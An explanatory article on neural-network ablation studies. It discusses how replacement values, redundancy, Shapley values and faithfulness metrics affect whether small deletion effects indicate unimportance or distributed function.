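# Do Small Ablation Effects Show Unimportance or Distributed Function in Neural Networks?

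## What is measured when a weight or edge is deleted?

Ablation means removing one part of a trained neural network, running the network again, and measuring what changed. Researchers use it to work out what each part does. The idea comes from physiology, where experimenters cut out pieces of an animal's brain and observed what the animal could no longer do. In a neural network, the cut is exact and easy to undo, so a researcher can delete every part in turn and measure each effect. Often most of the effects are tiny. Some researchers conclude that the deleted part does not matter, and others that the work is spread over so many parts that deleting any one of them changes little.

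### The parts

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function that bends or clips it. A weight is a single number, learned in training, that scales the signal from one unit to another. What comes out of the neuron is its activation. For neuron i with inputs x_j,

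x_i = f( Σ_j w_ij · x_j )

The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. An experimenter can interfere with either.

Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output to it. Some of that output comes from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token at a time. At the end, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. The loss measures prediction error and is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability.

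### What a deletion takes away

The smallest possible deletion is a single weight. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla), an early paper on shrinking networks, defined deletion as setting a parameter to 0 and freezing it there. Deleting one parameter can remove many connections if they share it. In the paper's network for reading handwritten digits, 2,578 parameters controlled about 100,000 connections. Connections also share parameters in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision that Dhawan (2026) subjected to systematic deletions in *FlyHack*. The model has 604 connection strengths, one for each connected pair of cell types, and about 1.5 million connections between individual neurons, so setting one strength to zero silences about 2,500 connections on average.

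Deleting a neuron removes many weights at once. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) deleted neurons from a small digit classifier by setting all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero, which meant 784 weights per neuron in the first layer.

The meaning of "edge" varies more between papers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an edge is one nonzero entry in a weight matrix, so deleting an edge means deleting one weight. In most work on language models, an edge is much larger. For example, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) represents the transformer as a graph of "writers" and "readers". The writers are the token embedding (the list of numbers each token starts with), each attention head and each MLP. The readers are the inputs to later attention layers and MLPs, plus the final logits. Each writer has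 an edge to every reader downstream of it.

Senthil Kumar reports 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP. Inputs to the attention layers account for 870 of these edges, since the first layer receives input from one upstream component and each later layer from 13 more than the one before. The MLP inputs add 1,014, because each MLP also receives input from the heads in its own layer. Inputs to the final logits make up the remaining 157.

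Cutting one of these edges changes the input to only one component. The weights stay the same, and the head at the start of the edge still sends the same output to every other component that reads from it.

Researchers also delete directions, which are patterns across many activations. Deleting a direction means subtracting that pattern and leaving the rest. If v is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the result is v − (v·d)d. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and we delete the direction in which both rise equally. Each activation falls by 2, which leaves 1 and −1. Both neurons remain and their activations still differ by 2, but the average has fallen from 2 to 0.

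### The single effect

To turn a deletion into a number, the experimenter needs a score M for the behaviour of interest. It might be the logit of the right answer, or the share of images the network classifies correctly. In Dhawan's main test it is the strength of the motion the fly model reports in the true direction when a grating drifts past. The single effect of component j is the fraction of that score which disappears when j alone goes:

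e_j = (M_full − M_without j) / M_full

This example network has two inputs, set to 2 and 1, two neurons, A and B, and an output that adds their activations. A has weights 3 and 1, so its activation is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. B has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 1·2 + 1·1 = 3. The output, which serves as the score, is 7 + 3 = 10.

| Deleted component | Output without it | Single effect |
|---|---|---|
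| Weight from input 1 to A | 4 | 0.6 |
| Weight from input 2 to A | 9 | 0.1 |
| Weight from input 1 to B | 8 | 0.2 |
| Weight from input 2 to B | 9 | 0.1 |
| Neuron A | 3 | 0.7 |
| Neuron B | 7 | 0.3 |

An effect of 0.1 means that the deletion lowered the output by a tenth on this input, with everything else in place. The effect can also be negative. If the weight from input 2 to A were −1, the full output would be 8, and deleting that weight would raise it to 9, for an effect of −0.125. The four weight effects in the table add up to 1 only because this network just adds its inputs. In a network with clipping or several layers, the effects need not add up to 1.

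The same calculation applies to the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues ablated, which classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing the most influential neuron in its first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, an effect of 0.47, while removing another neuron in that layer lowered it by 1.4 points, an effect of about 0.015.

When the score is the loss, researchers usually report the plain difference without dividing it by the full model's score. The sign flips because deleting a useful part raises the loss. Dividing is also risky when the full model's score is close to zero, because a trivial change then looks enormous.

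### What goes in the gap

Deleting a component means replacing the output it sends to the rest of the network with some other value. Li and Janson (2024) define the usual choices for this value in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

Zero ablation puts in 0. For a single weight this is the obvious choice, and it is what Le Cun and his co-authors did.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. The component still contributes its usual level, but it no longer responds to the current input. Dhawan computed these averages from six calibration movies whose motion ran in different directions from the motion in the test.

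The remaining approach is to borrow a value from a different run of the network. In resample ablation the other input is a random draw. In counterfactual ablation it is a matched partner, an input that keeps most of the original but changes the part that matters. A standard test prompt runs "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the model should answer "John". The partner prompt has the same wording with other names. An edge cut this way delivers what it would have delivered for the other names, so the reader still gets a normal-looking signal about a sentence of this shape. Senthil Kumar writes the input to reader r as

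x_r = Σ_w [ z_wr · a_w + (1 − z_wr) · ã_w ]

where a_w is writer w's output on the original prompt, ã_w is its output on the partner, and z_wr is 1 for an open edge and 0 for a cut one.

Li and Janson call zero, mean and resample ablation "total" because the replacement contains no information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation is only "partial" because the partner prompt depends on the original and can therefore carry some information about it. Different replacements can give different numbers for the same component, so a reported effect is incomplete without its replacement value.

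### How many parts there are

The fly model has few enough connection strengths, 604, that Dhawan could delete each one separately in ten trained versions of the model, running every deletion three times. Senthil Kumar's graphs range from 2,041 edges for GPT-2 to 43,993 for Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights. In these graphs, each attention head and each MLP is a single block.

Even a very small language model can have a very large number of individual weights to test. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrites the model so that every pair of meaningful endpoints, such as a token and a logit, has its own explicit "virtual" weight, which raises the count to roughly 331 million. Measuring each virtual weight's effect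 on the loss was impractical, so the paper uses samples for much of the network.

How small an effect we should expect depends on the number of components. If the effects added up to 1 and every component had an equal share, each connection strength in the fly model would have an effect of about 0.17%, each edge in the Qwen graph 0.0023%, and each parameter of the one-layer transformer about one part in three million. With this many components, even one that contributes its full share should have a tiny effect.

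### Where the method came from

Physiologists argued about small lesion effects long before neural networks existed. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Flourens made small lesions in animal brains and found no specific loss of mental function. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, attribute this partly to crude instruments. When Flourens removed larger parts, he did see losses. Animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. He concluded that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the cerebrum. Franz Joseph Gall, who believed that each faculty had its own place in the brain, distrusted the method. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he asked how anyone could be sure that the damage stopped at the part removed, and he denied that losing a function after a cut shows that the missing part alone is responsible for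 it. Paul Broca later described a famous case supporting localisation, a patient who could say only "tan" and whose autopsy showed damage in the left frontal lobe.

Karl Lashley took up the question again in the 1920s with rats and mazes. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, describes how Lashley came to think that the total mass of brain tissue mattered more than any particular region. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiments in 1931. One of his objections was that running a maze might not measure intelligence at all.

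Artificial intelligence borrowed the word "ablation" in the 1970s, when Allen Newell used it for removing components from speech-recognition systems. For neural networks the early motive was economy. Le Cun and his co-authors wanted smaller networks that would generalise better, so they looked for the weights whose deletion would raise the error least. Deleting each weight and measuring again was too laborious for them, even with 2,600 parameters, and they estimated the damage from calculus instead. At the end of training the error sits at the bottom of a valley, so what counts is how sharply it curves upward as the weight moves to zero. Their estimate for weight u_k is

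s_k = h_kk · u_k² / 2

where h_kk is that curvature. They called the result the weight's saliency, and weights with low saliency were "unimportant". Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the goal but objected that this method and its rivals often removed the wrong weights.

More recent work deletes parts of a network to explain how it works. In circuit discovery, researchers ablate as much of the network as they can while keeping one behaviour intact, and propose that the remaining parts form the circuit for that behaviour. Other researchers have returned to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) profiles the effects of deleting one weight across a body of text to explain when that weight matters.

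Neural network research inherited ablation from neuroscience, along with a disagreement about how to interpret small effects. Meyes and colleagues describe the neuron whose removal lowered performance by 1.4 points as making a negligible contribution, and list it with three others from a layer of 20 as top candidates for pruning. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) considered similar results, in which small lesions produced no symptoms or only temporary ones, but took them to show that the mechanism of a habit is not confined to any one small area.

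Lashley also made large lesions and found that memory loss grew with the amount of tissue removed and, within wide limits, did not depend on where it came from. He suggested that this might mean either that the cells serving a habit are scattered widely and evenly or that no cells specialise in it. Meyes and colleagues also deleted pairs of neurons from the same classifier and found that removing two together did more damage than the sum of their single effects. On its own, a drop of 1.4 points after one deletion is equally consistent with a neuron that does almost nothing, one that does a modest share of a large task, one that has a backup, or one whose helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel.

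## Which mechanisms can all produce a small effect?

A network's score depends on which of its components are intact. Call the full set of components N, and write v(S) for the score when only the components in S are intact and all the trained weights stay as they were. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use the vocabulary of game theory for this: the components are players, S is a coalition and v is the payoff. With the full score set to 1, the single effect of component j and the joint effect of a set T are

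e_j = v(N) − v(N without j)

E(T) = v(N) − v(N without T)

A group of 100 components has 2^100 subsets, about 1.3 × 10^30, and half of them leave out component j. Adding j to each of these subsets could change the score by a different amount. The single effect measures that change only for the subset in which the other 99 components are all working. Two networks can therefore have the same single effect for j even if adding j changes their scores differently in almost all the other subsets.

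### Six cases with 100 components

In each of these cases, deleting any one component costs 1% of the score or less.

- **Unused.** The rest of the network does the job, and none of the 100 components contributes anything.
- **Additive.** Each component adds 0.01 to the score.
- **Threshold.** The score is 1 while any 50 components remain and 0 below that. Fifty deletions cost nothing, and the fifty-first costs everything.
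- **Copies.** Two of the components can each do the whole job alone. The other 98 do nothing.
- **Opposed paths.** One component influences the score along two paths. One path raises the score by 0.5, the other lowers it by 0.5, and other parts of the network supply the score of 1. Deleting the component cuts both paths at once.
- **Rare.** The score is the share of inputs that the network gets right, and each component is essential for its own 1 input in 1,000.

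| Case | Deleted together | Single effect of each | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | All 100 components | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | All 100 components | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | Any 51 components | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies | Both copies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposed paths | Both paths of one component | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | All 100 components | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

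The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. It is 1 for the threshold and the copies and 0 in every other case, so deleting components in groups reveals only those two cases. To detect the opposed paths, the researcher has to work at a finer scale and cut one path at a time.

When a component matters only for rare inputs, a different remedy is needed, which is to score those inputs separately. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier that fails completely on one class loses only about 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for filters (groups of neurons that search the whole image for one pattern) that mattered for a single class but not for accuracy in general. Deleting the 20 most important filters for "carousel" cut the network's accuracy on carousels to 8%, while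 overall performance held up. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found a similar result for AlexNet, an older image classifier, where deleting the ten neurons most informative about one class lowered the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average.

### Redundant causes

The case of the copies is an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation, called overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a version in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle still breaks if only one of the throws is removed. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw is a cause.

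The components do not have to be identical. Mueller imagines two neurons that both push a third towards its maximum. Either one alone gets it most of the way there, so the other adds little. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while the third predicts country names. The first two would look redundant on a narrow set of test questions, even though they respond to different things.

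In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have had the same effect if hers had missed. The equivalent in a network is a backup that stays inactive while the main component works. The function v is identical for copies and for a perfect backup, because the score is 1 with either component intact and 0 with neither. No set of deletions can therefore distinguish the two cases from the final score alone. A researcher would have to check whether the backup's activity changes when the main component is deleted.

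Mueller concedes that true overdetermination may be uncommon. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, though researchers had found cases of preemption. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, and each effect is measurable.

The number of tests needed to find redundant sets by brute force grows quickly. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Senthil Kumar's 2,041-edge graph of GPT-2 small has about 2.1 million pairs of edges. Large random deletions can show that redundancy exists somewhere with fewer tests. Deleting a random half of the components will remove both copies about a quarter of the time, and deleting any 51 will cross the threshold.

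Another approach is to run the comparison from the other end, starting with nothing and restoring one component. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out when this helps. They start either from a normal run and corrupt one component's activation ("noising"), or from a corrupted run and restore one activation ("denoising"). They then sort connections into three kinds of logic gate. Here are the results for two components that together produce a score of 1:

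| Gate | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 1 | 0 |
| OR (either is enough) | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER (each gives half) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary ablation misses the OR gate, but restoring a component reveals it. When Chen and colleagues sorted the edges of GPT-2 small this way, removing a single OR edge had little effect. For the AND gate, the two single effects sum to 2 although the joint effect is only 1, so large single effects can overstate a group's effect, just as small ones can understate it.

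Some search methods delete components one at a time and keep each deletion that does no harm. On an OR gate, such a search removes whichever component it tries first, then keeps the other because it is now essential. The resulting circuit works, but which component it includes depends on the order of the search.

Even the two-way test fails on the threshold case. If the network needs 50 components, restoring one to a network with none leaves the score at 0. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller version, in which any two of three sources together reveal a fact, but one source alone reveals nothing about it. The fact can therefore still be recovered after the loss of any one source.

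Their paper is about information rather than ablation, but it contains a useful ratio. They add up the information lost by removing each source on its own and divide by the total information. The ratio is 0 for three perfect copies, 1 if only one source carries the information, and 3 when the target is the exclusive-or of three bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1), because losing any bit loses all the information. For ablation, the matching ratio is the sum of the single effects divided by the joint effect. It is 1 in the additive case and 0 for the copies and the threshold.

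### Squared error makes small shares look smaller

A network can do purely additive work and still have single effects that fall far short of the joint effect. Suppose n components each add y/n to an output whose correct value is y, and the loss is the square of the error. Deleting k components leaves the output short by ky/n, so

loss after k deletions = (k/n)² · y²

A single deletion has an effect of y²/n², and deleting everything has an effect of y². Each single effect is therefore 1/n² of the joint effect, and the n single effects add up to only 1/n of it.

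With n = 100, each component contributes exactly 1% of the total. Deleting one causes 0.01% of the joint loss, and the hundred single effects sum to 1%. Deleting ten causes 1% of the joint loss, a hundred times as much as deleting one, and deleting half causes 25%.

The other 99% sits in the cross terms. If c_i is the contribution of component i, then

(Σ c_i)² = Σ c_i² + Σ_{i≠j} c_i · c_j

The 100 squared terms are the effects of removing each component alone. The other 9,900 terms are cross terms of the same size, and each appears only when both of its components are removed. Nothing in this network is redundant. If we scored the network by its output instead of its squared error, it would be the additive case in the first table.

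The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the missing contributions all push the output in the same direction. If each component fed a separate output, or if the contributions varied independently around zero from one input to the next, the cross terms would vanish or average out. Each of the n single effects would then be 1/n of the joint effect.

The other assumption is that the full network starts with no error. If its output is already too low by r, one deletion costs

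(r + y/n)² − r² = 2ry/n + y²/n²

If r is a tenth of y and n = 100, the new first term is twenty times the second. In training, errors in the two directions tend to balance, and at a minimum of the loss, terms like 2ry/n cancel on average.

### The expansion behind weight pruning

The early pruning methods apply the same algebra to a whole network. If each weight u_i changes by a small amount δu_i, the error changes by

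δE = Σ_i g_i·δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii·δu_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij·δu_i·δu_j + higher-order terms

Here g_i is the slope of the error as weight i changes, and the h_ij are the entries of the Hessian, a square table of curvatures. Each diagonal entry h_ii is the curvature of the error when only weight i changes, and the off-diagonal entries describe how changes in two weights combine to affect the error.

Optimal Brain Damage simplifies the Taylor expansion of the error in three ways. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the slopes are zero, and it ignores the higher-order terms. It also drops the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, because the full matrix for the network Le Cun and colleagues studied had 6.5 million entries and was very hard to compute. Deleting a weight means δu_i = −u_i, so the predicted damage from deleting it, called its saliency, is h_ii·u_i²/2. The predicted damage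 from deleting many weights is the sum of their saliencies.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries can miss nearly all of the error caused by deleting many weights together. In the squared-error example, suppose each contribution is a weight of y/100 on an input of 1. Every entry of the Hessian, on or off the diagonal, equals 2. Each saliency is y²/10,000, which is exactly the increase in error from deleting one weight. The saliencies sum to y²/100, but deleting all 100 weights raises the error by y².

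On their digit-recognition network, Le Cun and colleagues found that the sum of saliencies predicted the damage well until they had deleted about 800 of the 2,578 parameters, or roughly 30%. They attributed the growing mismatch after that to the off-diagonal terms, which grow disproportionately as more weights are deleted, and the higher-order terms, which matter more for large weights. They had deleted the least salient weights first, so the agreement up to 30% is weak evidence that the sum would predict the damage from deleting other weights.

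Hassibi and Stork kept the whole Hessian in their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon. They also let all the other weights adjust to limit the damage. Their saliency for weight w_q is

L_q = w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for that weight in the inverse of the Hessian. They tested this on a tiny network with nine weights that had learned exclusive-or. Optimal Brain Damage picked a weight whose loss the network could not recover from, even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a different weight, adjusted the other eight and got back to zero error. From other starting points the older method sometimes chose correctly, but only the newer one did so every time. To their surprise, every problem they examined had a strongly non-diagonal Hessian.

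When the remaining weights can adjust after a deletion, a low saliency shows that the deleted weight is replaceable, even if it contributed to the output. In the squared-error example, the other 99 weights can make up for the loss of one weight of y/100 by each growing about 1%. The deleted weight's Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency is therefore essentially zero, although it contributed as much as each of the others. This makes the measure suitable for shrinking a network but not for finding out what the trained network was doing.

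Both methods also rely on the shape of the error near the intact network. The threshold score is flat there, with all slopes and curvatures zero, so no expansion of this kind would predict the collapse at the fifty-first deletion.

### The Shapley value

One way to give redundant parts some credit is to average over many backgrounds instead of using only the intact network. Put the components in a random order and add them one at a time to an empty network. Record how much the score rises when component j arrives. The Shapley value of j is the average of that rise over all n! possible orders:

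φ_j = (1/n!) Σ_R [ v(P_j and j) − v(P_j) ]

where P_j is the set of components that come before j in order R. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players wins.

With two copies, the one added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2. In the threshold case, the component added fiftieth gets all the credit. Each component is fiftieth in 1% of the orders, so each gets 0.01.

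The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. A component that never changes the score gets 0. Two interchangeable components get equal values. If the score is the sum of two scores, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two scores. The values of all the components sum to the joint effect of deleting them all.

These conditions also limit what we can learn about mechanism from the Shapley value. The 100 components are interchangeable in the additive, threshold and squared-error cases, so each must get 0.01 of the joint effect in all three. Under the rule about sums, averaging over inputs still dilutes a rare component, so its Shapley value is 0.001, the same as its single effect.

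Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examined how the Shapley value relates to the single effect, which they call the leave-one-out value. Component j comes last in one out of every n orders, and only then does its arrival give the single effect. So

φ_j = (1/n)·e_j + (the contribution of all the other orders)

With 100 components, the comparison that ablation makes has a weight of 1% in the Shapley value. The Shapley value can still equal the ablation effect e_j. In the additive case, the other comparisons contribute exactly 99% of e_j, so the two measures match. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore go too far when they argue that the measures cannot be equal whenever this remaining contribution is nonzero. But there is no general reason for them to match, and for the copies the Shapley value is 1/2 while the ablation effect is 0.

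An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, which takes too much computation, so in practice researchers sample random orders. For a face classifier with 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou needed about 100,000 samples per filter with plain sampling. They reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by concentrating on those whose place among the top 100 was still in doubt. The ranking did identify important filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Deleting the 20 with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while deleting 20 at random left it unchanged.

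Another drawback is that the average includes many subsets in which the trained network barely functions. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance fell to almost nothing once enough filters were missing, and they saved time by counting contributions in those cases as zero.

A positive Shapley value also does not show that a component is needed. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example with three measurements in a chain, each equal to the previous one plus noise. Only the last directly affects the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, even though the first two measurements add nothing once the last is known. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that contribution and redundancy are separate questions. To detect redundancy, they replace the average over backgrounds with the minimum, so a component counts as non-redundant only if it helps against every background.

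The method requires that a component which adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. An AND gate violates this requirement because each half adds nothing alone but produces the full effect once the other half is present. Taking the minimum would therefore label both halves redundant, even though both are essential.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the result is 11–0, no single vote was, but it seems wrong to conclude that nobody caused the victory. Their degree of responsibility is

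1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this one decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the 6–5 election each winning vote has responsibility 1.

For a network, we can ask how responsible a component is for keeping the score at its full value. With two copies, deleting one makes the other decisive, so each has responsibility 1/2. In the threshold case, 50 other components must be deleted before a given component becomes decisive, so its responsibility is 1/51. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can read responsibility as a measure of fault tolerance. Three interchangeable parts have responsibility 1/3 each, and the system survives the loss of any two.

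| Case | Single effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility for the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Squared error (as a share of the joint loss) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.01 | 1/51 |
| Copies (each) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opposed paths (the whole component) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 on its own input, 0 on the rest |

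Each additive component gets 1 because losing it lowers the score below its full value. If the outcome were instead that the score stays at 0.5 or above, each would get 1/51, like the threshold components. The measure needs a yes-or-no outcome, and the choice of outcome can change the result by a factor of 51.

Responsibility also depends on how much detail the causal model contains. In a simple model of the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have responsibility 1/2. In a model that records whose rock hit first, Billy has 0. Suzy has 1 if we allow a situation in which she does not throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses, and 1/2 if we don't. Likewise, if the model has a separate variable for each of the opposed paths, we can hold the harmful path fixed while deleting the component, and the component's responsibility rises from 0 to 1.

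Finding k can also be slow, because it requires searching for the smallest set of changes that makes the component decisive. Chockler and Halpern show that in general this is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

The degree of responsibility also does not measure size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both back the winner. If the large voter may split their votes, the small voter has responsibility 1/2, because a single change, splitting the large voter's votes 500–500, would make the small voter's vote decisive. If the rules forbid splitting, the small voter can never be decisive and has responsibility 0. In a network, turning an activation down instead of deleting it is equivalent to splitting votes, so a very weak component could score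 1/2 or 0 depending on whether the experimenter allows partial ablations.

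## How much depends on the replacement value, the score and the test inputs?

In the cases above, deleting a component simply took its contribution away. In a real network, the choice of replacement value can change the measured effect a hundredfold. Suppose a component's output varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ, the rest of the network passes it straight through, and the loss is the squared distance from the intact network's output. Replacing the component's output with a constant c then costs, on average,

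(c − μ)² + σ²

Replacing it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input costs 2σ². With μ = 10 and σ = 1:

| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 101 |
| Value from another input | 2 |
| Mean | 1 |

This component conveys information about the current input only through its variation around 10, and all three replacements destroy that variation. Zeroing also shifts the output by 10, which accounts for 100 of the 101. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly splits an attention head's output into an average and a variation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses on a single scale.

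If a neuron's mean activation μ is 0, zero ablation and mean ablation are identical. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found that the activations of most attention neurons they studied centre on zero, and that the two methods gave similar results. When they ablated a random half of these neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Using values from runs on random text lowered accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%. They also tried replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value. In RoBERTa, another language model, this preserved performance best of the three constants when half the neurons were ablated, but worst when 90% were.

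### Unfamiliar values and leaked information

Vision transformers split an image into patches and process each one as a token. Some also have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that zeroing the four registers in a model called DINOv3 reduced its image classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with average values, random noise with the right mean and variance, or registers from other images kept accuracy between 62.0% and 62.1%. The model apparently needs plausible values in the registers, but for this task it doesn't need them to contain information about the current image.

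Parodi and colleagues argue that these gentler replacements still changed the model's internal features. The evidence is thin for DINOv3, whose patch features kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the originals (1 means the same direction). It is stronger for DINOv2 with registers, where the similarity fell to about 0.95 and accuracy still moved by no more than half a point. But for the token that summarises the whole image, substituting the mean did as much damage as zeroing. Both reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

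Zero can also be the less damaging replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeros did significantly less damage than means in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One plausible reason is that units in such networks often output exactly zero when their pattern is absent, so the next layer receives zeros far more often than the average value.

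The choice of replacement value often matters less for components with large effects. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and finds that one of them, the first MLP, ranks highest for factual recall whether the replacement is zero, a mean or a value from another prompt.

Mean ablation can leave information in place if the average comes from the input under test. Suppose a motion-sensitive cell has an average activation of 0.9 during a movie that drifts right and 0.1 during one that drifts left. If we replace its activation with its average over the same movie, later cells still receive a different value for each direction, so the measured effect of the ablation could be zero. Averaging over both movies removes this difference because the replacement value is always 0.5. In the fly model, Dhawan found that averages from the same stimulus made tiny sets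 of connections look sufficient, although most of those sets had no path from the eye to the output.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that no training input ever produced. In the first example, the 100 units of loss from the shift are spoofing. Their remedy is to fix the component at whatever constant does the least harm:

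a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) is the model's output with the component held at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the task's inputs.

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component. They argue that this question makes optimal ablation, in a certain sense, the canonical choice. If a method chooses its replacement independently of the current input, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, always gives the smallest effect of any such method. That constant can't help the model by leaking information about the current input, because it carries none. Any extra damage from zeros, means or random draws must therefore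 be spoofing.

The best constant to substitute for a component's output is not always its mean. Suppose a component outputs −1 and 1 equally often, and the rest of the network uses only the square of that number. The square is always 1, so the component conveys nothing useful about the input. Replacing the output with its mean, 0, still produces an effect because it changes the square, while replacing it with 1 produces none.

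Li and Janson tested the method on indirect object identification (IOI), the task with the "Mary gave the apple to" prompts. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resample-ablation effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. If their argument is right, most of the zero-ablation effect for a typical component was due to spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components much as counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

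If zeroing a component barely moves the output away from the intact model's, the optimal effect on the same score must be at least as small, so spoofing can't explain a tiny effect on that score. Spoofing could explain a tiny effect on a score that can go up as well as down, such as accuracy, because a false signal may happen to favour the right answer and offset the damage from deletion.

Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one. They also concede that if a component always sends strong, specific information, no value of it is neutral and some spoofing remains. The optimised constant might also activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. But the possibility matters when trying to tell an unneeded component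 from one with a backup, since a good backup also makes the optimal effect small. Their score also can't distinguish harmful components from useful ones, because it measures distance from the intact model's own predictions, and removing either kind increases that distance.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Li and Janson find each constant by gradient descent, and the best constants depend on which components are ablated. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, the running time of Li and Janson's method becomes intractable as models grow.

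### One circuit, many scores

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes (whole components), edges or longer paths, what they replaced the ablated activations with, and whether they intervened at every token or only some.

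Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit, the one for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. They had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues cut edges at the specified tokens instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was larger than the whole model's. Scores were lower with resampled values than with means, and lower when they ablated at every token position than at the specified tokens.

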